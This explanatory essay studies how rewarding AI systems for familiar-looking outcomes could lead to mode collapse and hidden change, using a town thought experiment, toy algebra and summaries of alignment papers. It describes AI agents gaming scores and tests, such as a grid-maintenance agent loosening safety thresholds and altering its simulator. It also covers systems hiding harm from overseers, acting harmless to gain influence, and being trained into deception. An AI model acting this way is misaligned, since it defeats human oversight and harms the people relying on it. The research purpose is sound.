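Mode collapse is when a model concentrates on a few of the many outputs it could plausibly give. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name a US state, which tends to produce California and Texas repeatedly. The model still retains information about the other states. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the states with a probability for each, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

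In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed measurements. They used Olmo 3, a language model whose developers had released copies from every stage of training, and generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They measured variety of meaning by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and calculating how far apart the lists were. By the end of training, a version that reasons before answering had kept 38% of the base model's variety, and a version that answers directly had kept 34%. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

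Individual outputs can be good even when the set has lost variety. In the story experiments, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while variety of meaning fell by 63%. In the reasoning version, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over the same training, so someone who checked only the wording would have concluded that the stories had become more diverse.

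Typicality bias can't be the whole cause. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning to imitate answers from two other models, before any preference training. Preference training then removed another 4 percentage points. In the version that answers directly, imitation removed 38 points and preference training 23. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the data, since the direct version imitated a wider range of sources. Part of the loss is also welcome, because a model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied. When they looked only at correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one programming task and 83% on a test of following instructions.

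Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also blame narrow training data. They had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and compared features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but this order reversed after the models were trained to follow instructions. Adding more examples to that training reduced variety further. The researchers attribute the reversal to larger models reproducing a narrow set of examples more faithfully.

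Outputs could also lose variety because reward training maximizes average reward. A policy's average reward can't exceed the reward of the top-scoring output, so a policy that always produces that output does at least as well as any mixture, even if the reward model has no preference for the familiar. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is enough to cause collapse. In practice, collapse may take more training than models usually get. Karouzos and colleagues found that a version of Olmo trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no imitation or preference training first, kept 93% of the variety.

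Collapse isn't inevitable either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same survey question match. Before further training, answers from three of their four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human answers did. After training on enough human answers, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers. This is good evidence that language models can learn an ordinary spread of answers when they are trained to match that spread. It doesn't help much when the target is a high score, and Skobelev and colleagues note that more preference data doesn't remove the causes of collapse built into preference training.

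The sharpening formula raises the reference model's probabilities to a power, which never changes their order, so the reference model's favorite should remain the favorite among equally good answers. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early blog post, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Both models favored 42 on some prompts, but their rankings of the numbers otherwise seemed unrelated. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, should roughly undo a pure sharpening, but it failed to restore varied answers before the text turned into nonsense. The post first attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but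 was later corrected because text-davinci-002 had apparently not been trained that way. Real collapse evidently involves more than the formula describes, and the output a model settles on need not be the one that was most familiar before.

### Agents that make their surroundings predictable

An agent that acts on its surroundings can also make them more familiar, whereas a language model can only choose more familiar text. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) trained agents to do this in video games and with simulated robots. At each step, the reward was the log-likelihood of the current state under a simple statistical model of the states the agent had already seen in that episode. This was the agents' only reward in the main experiments.

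The agents learned to be quite active. In Tetris, where pieces keep falling and an unattended board fills up, the agent cleared rows and played about as well as one trained specifically not to lose. In a game with enemies that throw fireballs, it learned to dodge. In a maze with pursuing enemies and doors that moved between episodes, it searched for the doors because they led to a safe room. Searching made its early experience more surprising but its later experience much less so. The agent found this strategy only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring.

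They illustrate the same trade with a robot that stands outdoors in changeable weather. If it builds a shelter, conditions are unfamiliar during construction but steady afterward. An AI rewarded for the familiarity of many future weeks could likewise have reason to accept one very strange week, or take on one large project, in return for years of predictable weeks.

For a SMiRL agent, the familiar is whatever it has met recently, so a shelter becomes familiar once the agent has spent time inside. A fixed reward model's scores don't change in this way. Berseth and colleagues also tested something closer to a fixed standard. They started the statistical model with a Tetris board of their choice, such as a checkerboard, and the agent then arranged pieces to resemble it. This suggests that a record of present conditions could keep an agent close to those conditions. But the Tetris record covered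 the entire board, and they stress that an agent's behavior depends heavily on which observations it receives.

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined that dependence. One of its test worlds had an empty room and a busy room with moving particles, which the agent could freeze by tagging them. The agent saw only a small area around itself. An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations, as in SMiRL, often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. Another agent had a model of the parts of the world it couldn't currently see and was rewarded for keeping its beliefs about the whole world within a narrow range. It went into the busy room, found the particles and froze them. In a shooting game, agents with the same reward sought out monsters and killed them.

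A wider view doesn't make such an agent more conservative, because the agent can no longer keep its score high by avoiding whatever changes, as it could with a narrow view, and has to stop the change instead. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that in an environment with living things, an agent like theirs might learn to trap or destroy them unless it expected cooperation to reduce uncertainty more. If the town's raters responded to the drained aquifer by adding thousands of sensors, a reward for predictable readings could give the AI a reason to control what people do near the sensors.

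All of this assumes that the surroundings change by themselves. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that can switch between reducing surprise and seeking it. It settled on reducing surprise in Tetris and on seeking it in a maze. In a world where nothing happens unless the agent acts, an agent that minimizes surprise can do nothing. A town is more like Tetris, because residents fall ill, pipes corrode and it snows even if the agent does nothing.

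The simulation closest to the town is of an office building. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, trained AI agents to set hourly electricity prices for simulated workers, who shifted their consumption to save money. The main reward was for a low energy bill, and some agents also received a smaller reward when a day's consumption resembled that of earlier days. Agents with the extra reward learned in about half the time and ended up with the same bill. Energy use also became steadier from day to day.

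Energy consumption became steady in a new pattern. The workers used no energy during the expensive hours and a great deal just before them. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such spikes would be bad for the grid if many buildings had them, and attribute them to a cost the simulation left out. Most of the shift came from the reward for a low bill, since agents without the familiarity reward eventually moved consumption out of the expensive hours too. But the familiarity reward did nothing to keep consumption where it had been before the AI arrived, and once the new pattern had repeated for long enough, it became the familiar one. A heavier weight on familiarity, about twice the best setting or more, led to worse bills and showed no sign of being a better safeguard.

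### Ordinary weeks and an unusual year

Suppose each week in the town has a 90% chance of being quiet and a 10% chance of including something notable, such as a carnival, a strike or an outbreak of flu. A quiet week is then the most ordinary kind. But if the weeks are independent, a year of 52 quiet weeks should happen only about once in 240 years. An AI that made every week quiet would therefore produce a very unusual year, even though each week in it was ordinary.

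Raters who compare two digests at a time might notice that both weeks were quiet, but they can only choose one and have no way to ask for more variety. The reward model learns a score for a single week, which cannot represent a preference that one week in ten be different. Detecting the change requires measuring the whole collection, for example by the probability that two independent draws coincide, which Skobelev and colleagues used for survey answers. For the three equally good answers above, this probability rises from 0.38 under the reference model to about 0.93 after sharpening, although every answer the policy gives was already normal before sharpening. Skobelev and colleagues also cite a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024) that found the same pattern with human writers. Help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

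The raters receive all the information they need over the course of the year, but the comparison form never asks them to put it together. This problem is easier to fix than changes in things the digest leaves out, such as the water table. If raters compared whole years, they could say that they missed the carnival. A familiarity score based on log-likelihood would still favor a year without one, because the most likely year is the one in which each week is of the most likely kind. The raters' other preferences would have to outweigh that score.

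A carnival that residents love has real value, which would often outweigh the preference for the familiar. The earlier example suggests that a moderate advantage in usefulness can overcome a familiarity bias as strong as the one in HelpSteer, though the bias for whole weeks may be stronger or weaker. The argument also depends on the AI making thousands of similar decisions, as it does for bus timetables, clinic appointments and street repairs. It applies much less to a single decision, such as whether to build a second reservoir. But if one company's system ran 500 towns, even reservoir decisions would be repeated. Each town could look normal to its own raters while the 500 lost whatever had made them different, such as buses that have been free since the 1960s.

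Less variety is not always a loss. Residents would be glad of a year without burst pipes, and the most likely way to get one is good maintenance. Whether less variety is good depends on how the AI makes the weeks predictable. It could keep the flu out of the digest by running an excellent vaccination campaign, or by making appointments so hard to get that few cases reach the clinic's figures. If the two digests read the same, they get the same familiarity score.

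## When hidden change pays

The AI's choice between vaccinating residents and blocking their appointments depends on the penalty for each and what else it gains from each. Blocking appointments carries the smaller penalty. More generally, an AI that is penalized for visible change but not for hidden change has a reason to make changes that the score doesn't register. Simple algebra shows when that reason is strong enough to matter.

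### A toy model

Let s be the amount of visible change that the AI makes in the town and u the amount of hidden change. Each unit of either earns the AI g, through some other part of its reward, such as lower running costs. Each also takes effort, which grows with the square of the change and comes to (c/2)s² and (c/2)u². The familiarity term subtracts a further (λ/2)s², where λ is the weight on familiarity. It subtracts nothing for u, because the score doesn't register hidden change. The AI therefore maximizes

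g(s + u) − (c/2)(s² + u²) − (λ/2)s²

and the best choice is s = g/(λ + c) and u = g/c.

The familiarity penalty has no effect on hidden change here, since λ doesn't appear in the formula for u. With g = 1 and c = 0.01, raising λ from 1 to 100 cuts visible change from about 1 to 0.01 and leaves hidden change at 100. Someone who read only the digests would conclude the AI had become a hundred times more careful. But the AI makes the same hidden changes it would have made without the penalty, so it hasn't moved anything out of sight. The penalty removes only the changes that might have alerted someone.

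A preference for familiarity shifts the AI from visible to hidden change only if one can substitute for the other. Suppose a drought leaves the town 10 units of water short. The AI can ration water, which residents notice, or pump more from the aquifer, which they don't, so s + u must equal 10. Without a familiarity term, the AI splits the job evenly, 5 and 5, because effort grows with the square of each amount. With λ = 1, it rations 0.1 units and pumps 9.9.

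| Visible / hidden change | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind of change earns its own gain | 100 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 0.01 / 100 |
| The two must add up to 10 | 5 / 5 | 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.001 / 9.999 |
| Hidden change always shows in full (u = s) | 100 / 100 | 2 / 2 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| Change earns nothing (g = 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Supporters of familiarity scores are hoping for the case in the third row. If every unit of pumping reduced the flow of the fountain in the main square by the same amount, penalizing the reduced flow would also protect the aquifer.

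Hiding a change usually takes extra work, so suppose that pumping takes ten times the effort of rationing instead of the same effort. Without a familiarity term, the AI responds to the drought mostly in the open, with 9.1 units of rationing and 0.9 of pumping. With λ = 1, it uses 0.9 units of rationing and 9.1 of pumping. The extra effort of hiding a change protects the aquifer only while it exceeds the penalty for visible change.

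Most hidden changes also leave some trace. If a tenth of the hidden change shows in the case where each kind of change earns its own gain, the penalty becomes (λ/2)(s + 0.1u)². At λ = 100, hidden change falls from 100 to about 1 if the AI can do nothing about the traces. If it can cancel them with visible adjustments in the opposite direction, it makes about 9 units of these adjustments, and hidden change falls only to about 89. For example, the ground above an emptying aquifer sinks a little and cracks the roads. An AI that could hide the cracks by resurfacing the roads before each week's filming would keep pumping.

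The squares keep the algebra short, and nobody has measured λ, g or c for a real system. But the pattern across the rows doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### What happens to everything the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes. People want more of each, so true utility rises strictly with every one. They model limited resources with a cost function that also rises strictly with every attribute and can't exceed zero. Once it reaches zero, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI maximizes a proxy that rises strictly with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

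Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its minimum. Otherwise, the AI could lower an ignored attribute, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy measures, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their second theorem covers the states that the cost function allows and that reach a given level of true utility. If the set of these states is closed and bounded for every level, then optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

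They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers score the system only on revenue and quality. Suppose these two start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and quality reach 7.07 and the other two reach their minimum of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own simulation, and true utility ended below its starting value whichever two attributes they scored.

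A pure familiarity score doesn't satisfy the assumptions of these theorems. It peaks when the town looks ordinary, and the AI then has no use for extra resources. But the one-step proof requires only one scored attribute that always improves the score as it increases. If the reward also includes savings on running costs, the AI can keep the familiar things at their familiar levels and increase the savings by taking resources from everything the reward leaves out.

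Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to prevent the harm in their model. If the AI keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, and the proxy matches true utility when those values are fixed, then any gain in the proxy score is a real gain. Optimizing a familiarity score does the opposite, because it holds the measured attributes fixed and lets the unmeasured ones change.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth thinks that the second theorem proves less than it seems to. In one of his examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. If they start with 3 of each, maximizing the proxy leaves them with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse. If they start with 2 of each, they end up in the same place, but this is slightly better than before because beauty couldn't fall far enough for the loss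 to outweigh the gain. Neth also points out that the condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can obviously fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some ignored feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximizing the proxy ends worse than doing nothing. In practice, whether the condition holds depends on what the digest omits. A town with an empty aquifer is worse than today's town however well the buses run, but better buses could make up for an empty lost-property office. Neth notes that the results concern only the long run, so they can't show how long the aquifer would last.

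### Worlds that pass inspection

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a similar worry through a thought experiment. A malicious AI, far more capable than people, can only propose future worlds and give honest instructions for building them, and people inspect each proposal before accepting or rejecting it. Any inspection is much simpler than a whole world, so the AI can design a world that passes every check and fill whatever the inspection misses with misery. Armstrong calls this a siren world. He argues that even without a malicious AI, the siren world is still a possible world, so a thorough enough search for the world that does best on inspection might find it.

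Such a search could also end in what he calls a marketing world. A marketing world hides no deliberate evil, but everything in it serves to impress the inspector, and it may be terrible in other respects. (Armstrong's suggested remedies mostly involve searching less hard.)

A high score for appearance isn't by itself evidence that a world is bad. If looks and substance were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the best-looking one would on average be as good as one picked at random. The argument holds only if looks and substance compete for something, as the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model compete for resources.

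Armstrong wrote about worlds that look wonderful. A world that only has to look ordinary is more worrying in one way, because people are less likely to question an ordinary week than an apparent paradise. If people examine claims less critically when the claims fit what they already believe, as schema congruity theory predicts, then they will scrutinize a normal-looking digest least.

In other ways, optimizing for the familiar is less worrying than optimizing for paradise, because an ordinary town already exists and paradise would have to be built. There is also a limit to how ordinary a world can look, though perhaps not to how wonderful, so a great many worlds may tie for the top score. The AI's choice among them then depends on how much effort each one takes and on its other rewards. A few pages of digest could describe vastly more strange worlds than familiar ones, so an AI that chose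 among them at random would almost certainly pick a strange one. But an AI won't choose at random if it has to start from the present and spend effort on every change.

### When a whole society looks fine

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines the same process across a society. Machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as less crime. Law enforcement comes to rely on systems that reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually these systems do so by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Legislation similarly comes to appear to address problems, while people lose the ability to perceive them.

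For a while people notice flaws in the measures and improve them. Then improving them becomes too complicated for people to do directly, and also comes to depend on trial and error against something measurable. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He expects that people really will be getting richer for some time, and that well-informed people will disagree about whether the situation is good.

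In this story the measures improve, which might make someone suspicious. Rewarding familiarity as well would remove that clue. The essay's second part describes a different danger, from systems that seek influence and act useful and harmless for as long as doing so gains them more influence. Such systems look ordinary as a tactic, and rewarding familiar-looking results would reward that tactic.

Both parts are informed speculation. Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. His later scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), assumes a harder alignment problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expects. He put it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each.

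Grue_Slinky (2019), in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, objects that people usually notice when a new tool solves the wrong problem. George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for linear optimization, in the 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar as an option, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky also asks why there was no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of 2019, when machine learning was already widespread.

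The story is a fair reminder that people don't follow absurd recommendations. But Dantzig could read the menu before dinner and refuse it. His method would have been harder to correct if it had bought and cooked the food itself while keeping his plate looking the same. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits the critic's view better than Christiano's, because users noticed the flattery and OpenAI rolled the update back within days. But we can't tell from the failures people noticed how many they missed.

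### The cheapest way to look ordinary

None of this explains why an AI that is supposed to keep the town looking like itself wouldn't just leave it alone, which takes no effort. Every detail of the real town fits every other detail because all of them are real. To fake the town, the AI has to make the hidden change and also conceal it from a resident digging a well, an auditor asking for invoices and a journalist looking into the town. Each new check makes faking harder, while leaving the town alone still takes no effort.

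Armstrong concedes much of this for worlds that look wonderful. It may be easier to be happy than to pretend to be, and a siren world has to contain both its miseries and the machinery that hides them. The point is even stronger when the goal is to look ordinary, because a world that really is ordinary already exists.

The theory also supports the objection. In the toy model, an AI that gains nothing from change makes none, whatever the weight on familiarity. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study AIs that maximize a fixed score for outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behavior is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The danger arises when an AI knows enough about the world to bring about the outcome that scores highest.

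So doing nothing would be the best policy, and there would be little to worry about, if familiarity were the AI's whole reward, the town stayed the same when left alone, and the current town scored as high as anything the AI could turn it into. Each of these assumptions can fail.

### Other goals pay for change

Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The operators see fewer outages and passing tests while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Marklund and colleagues compare this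 to reports of agents that modify the tests meant to check their code. A familiarity term would hardly help, since a grid with few outages and passing tests looks familiar.

An operator could forbid changes to the thresholds. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually block any particular failure once they have identified it, but they doubt that anyone can list all of them in advance. They support this with a lower bound on the information that a safe score must contain:

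I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ ε)

Here I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the score r̂ carries about people's true preferences r*. V is the lowest acceptable performance, and ε is roughly the performance from maximizing a score unrelated to what anyone wants. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability ε. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about whichever outcome is easiest, if it tried.

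With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe score needs at least 4 million bits. Each choice between two digests provides at most one bit, so raters would need to make at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far larger.

The bound relies on strong assumptions. One is that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so a judgment about one week in the town would be no help in judging a nearly identical week. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value. They argue that the requirement stays large, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The bound also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable in the world.

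Familiarity is a partial answer here because, as Shah and colleagues argued, the present state of the world already reflects much of what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later added, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), that people keep improving their surroundings and that evolution has fitted their wants to the planet they live on. A score based on the state of the town could capture much of what people want without anyone making a comparison. But it would reflect only the features it registers, which don't include the groundwater.

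The most convincing reason to expect hidden change is that nearly every useful AI has goals besides keeping outcomes familiar. Some of these goals create more pressure than others. Once an AI has fully achieved the goal of keeping the taps running, more hidden change doesn't help, but there is no obvious limit to cutting costs.

Hidden change can also be good, as when the pipes under a street get new linings. In a later paper, Marklund and colleagues measure how bad an outcome is on a scale between two values. The baseline value is how well things would go if nobody deployed the AI, and the orthogonal value is how well they would go if events were unrelated to what people want. (Formally, the orthogonal value is the value of the random course of events that is simplest to describe and independent of people's preferences.) If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome falls slightly below the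 baseline, which is bad but not catastrophic. The further an outcome falls toward the orthogonal value, the more the AI has undone of what people had. An AI that treats the groundwater only as a resource has no reason to keep it in the state that people need.

### The town changes by itself

Even an AI with no other goal may have to act, because a town changes even when left alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish from the belt.

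An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. Krakovna and colleagues then penalized agents for departing from the starting state, using three different measures of departure. Under two of them, the agent took the dish away, so the customer never ate. Under the third, the agent didn't take the dish, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

The penalty can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This fixes the problem but creates another. In a second simulation, the belt carries a vase toward a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. In the town example, the equivalent would be an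 AI that prevents a flu outbreak and then makes sure the usual number of people fall ill. Updating the comparison at every step avoided both problems in these small simulations.

A learned familiarity score is closer to the penalty for leaving the starting state, since it compares the town with what raters and training texts treated as a normal week. Residents would probably prefer the AI to stay close to what would have happened without it, including the changes they make themselves, but nobody can show raters that version of events because it never happens.

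The drought in the toy model is an example of such drift. If the AI does nothing, the taps eventually run dry on camera and the score falls. It has to find 10 units of water, and the familiarity term makes pumping more attractive than rationing even if the AI has no other goal, such as saving money.

This answers the objection only where the honest remedy is more visible or more expensive than the hidden one. The best response to a corroding pipe is usually to replace it, which is also what residents want. Drift causes trouble when making outcomes look normal uses up something the score leaves out, as happens in a long drought but not with a pothole.

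### The real town has oddities

The remaining assumption was that nothing else the AI could produce would score higher than the town as it is. That is probably false, because the town has free buses, and it also has burst pipes and carnivals, which the most probable week would lack.

In the toy model, the penalty is therefore lowest at some distance d from the present, so it becomes (λ/2)(s − d)². With d = 5, λ = 1 and c = 0.01, an AI rewarded only for familiarity makes 4.95 units of visible change, almost enough to turn this town into an average one.

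Armstrong makes a similar point about happiness. One AI looks after people who are happy and free to do as they like. Another controls puppets that can act out any feeling convincingly. The second AI can get a higher score from an outside observer because it can adjust everything the observer checks. A staged town could have a perfectly typical week every week, while the real town occasionally has an unusual one. Leaving the town alone may still take the least effort, but it doesn't get the highest score.

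How much this matters depends on the size of the gap and the weight on familiarity, and nobody has measured either for whole states of a town. If the pull toward the average is as mild as the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in text, modest drawbacks would often outweigh it. The pull is also mainly a reason for visible change, and raters who know their own town would object if the buses started charging. The hidden version leaves the buses free but mentions fares in the digest, so only the raters' picture of the town changes.

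### What has to be true

Hidden change pays, and does harm, when five conditions hold together:

1. Something rewards change. It may be another goal, a world that drifts away from what looks normal, or a gap between the real town and the one that scores as most familiar. Otherwise the AI does best by leaving the town alone.
2. The score leaves out something that the AI can alter, and the traces are either too faint to matter or easy for the AI to cancel. If hidden change always shows, penalizing what shows limits both.
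3. The hidden change is useful to the AI, either because it earns something itself or because it replaces a visible change. Only in the second case does a heavier weight on familiarity increase it.
4. The AI is capable enough to find the hidden option, and that option costs less than the visible one once the familiarity penalty is included.
5. People need what the score leaves out, and it can fall far enough to make them worse off than they are today.

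In a long drought, the town with the weekly digest could meet all five conditions. If the water level in the wells were reported, the second condition would no longer hold for the aquifer, as long as the AI can't alter the readings.

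## Which failures survive stronger search and retraining

An AI capable enough to find a hidden change that raises its reward can also find errors in its reward model, and most of the errors researchers have found this way look absurd to people. Strong search against a frozen reward model, one that nobody updates while the AI optimizes, tends to end in results that raters would reject on sight. This counts against the prediction that the town would look normal while going wrong. The prediction is more plausible when developers keep retraining the reward model, because retraining removes only the failures that raters notice.

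### Absurd results from a frozen score

Image classifiers provided some early examples. A classifier gives a picture a probability for each class on a list, such as lion or library. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that maximize the probability of a chosen class. Some searches mutated pictures and kept the best, while others adjusted the pixels in whatever direction raised the probability fastest. People could recognize nothing in the resulting pictures, but the classifiers assigned them to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, including one picture of white-noise static classified as a lion.

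The classifiers had trained only on photographs or handwritten digits, a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, so they had not been trained to give the rest low scores. Better training changes what the same kind of search finds. To make a classifier adversarially robust, developers also train it on pictures altered to fool it, paired with the correct labels. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used one such classifier to generate pictures of a chosen class, fill in missing regions and increase resolution, just by maximizing its class scores. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that raising a class's probability under a robust classifier adds features that people associate with that class, whereas doing so under an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible, meaningless changes.

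Robustness therefore makes the results of strong search look more normal, but a convincing picture of a lion is not evidence that there was a lion. Similarly, with a more robust reward model for the town, an AI might produce a convincing digest of an ordinary week instead of the nonsense it would have produced with a weaker one.

Current reward models for text still have many visible failures. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues found that a top-ranked reward model scored some gibberish above answers from GPT-5, although it gave random text low scores. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues found that other leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. Raters who received a digest with flaws like these would know immediately that something was wrong,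 but this protects the town only if someone reads the digest before the AI acts on its plans.

### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens on the way to such extremes. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

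They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The KL divergence from the original model is then

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. (Strictly, this is an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).) The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

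- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n works best at d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 150 answers. The whole improvement disappears at d = 4 (16 nats), which would take about 24 million answers. Few developers would generate that many, so best-of-n is a fairly mild form of search. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each training step builds on the one before.

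The gold curve falls only when the gold model scores bad answers lower. Both models read the same text, so the experiment can't detect a failure that the text doesn't reveal. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since labels may also differ from what people want, as when raters choose an answer that only appears to be right. In the town, a gold model that read the same digests as the proxy could give steadily rising scores while the aquifer emptied.

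Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality.

More recent measurements show how little extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. Their theory limits the true improvement to roughly a constant times

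√min(KL, ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons. Once the KL divergence exceeds about ln M, which is 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons, optimizing further can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

In the experiments, the best true score achievable with each proxy grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxies, a formula with ln M instead of √(ln M) fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, and have not yet tested the law with human raters or a fully trained policy.

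Rentschler and Roberts (2026) describe a less absurd failure in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small language model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to how likely the same model, acting as a judge, was to answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. A reader skimming for a confident tone might miss the errors that checking the arithmetic would reveal.

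### What retraining removes and leaves

Developers can respond to such failures by showing raters the AI's latest outputs, training the reward model on the new comparisons and optimizing again. This removes the reward for failures that raters notice and mark down, but not for those they miss. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, one participant argues that this process can gradually turn accidental misrepresentation into sophisticated deception, because training discourages only the cases that people catch.

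Suppose the town's AI has 100 ways of scoring well without doing what residents want, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are hidden. In each round of retraining, raters have a 50% chance of catching each obvious one and a 1% chance of catching each hidden one. Once they catch one, it never scores well again.

| Rounds of retraining | Obvious failures left | Hidden failures left | Hidden failures left if audits raise the chance to 20% |
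|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 1.1 |

Without audits, hidden failures rise from 10% of all failures to 77% after five rounds of retraining and 99% after ten. Retraining creates none of these hidden failures, and the total number of failures falls from 100 to about 9 over those ten rounds. But if the AI is still optimizing just as hard, it may rely on the remaining 9 more than it did when easier tricks were available.

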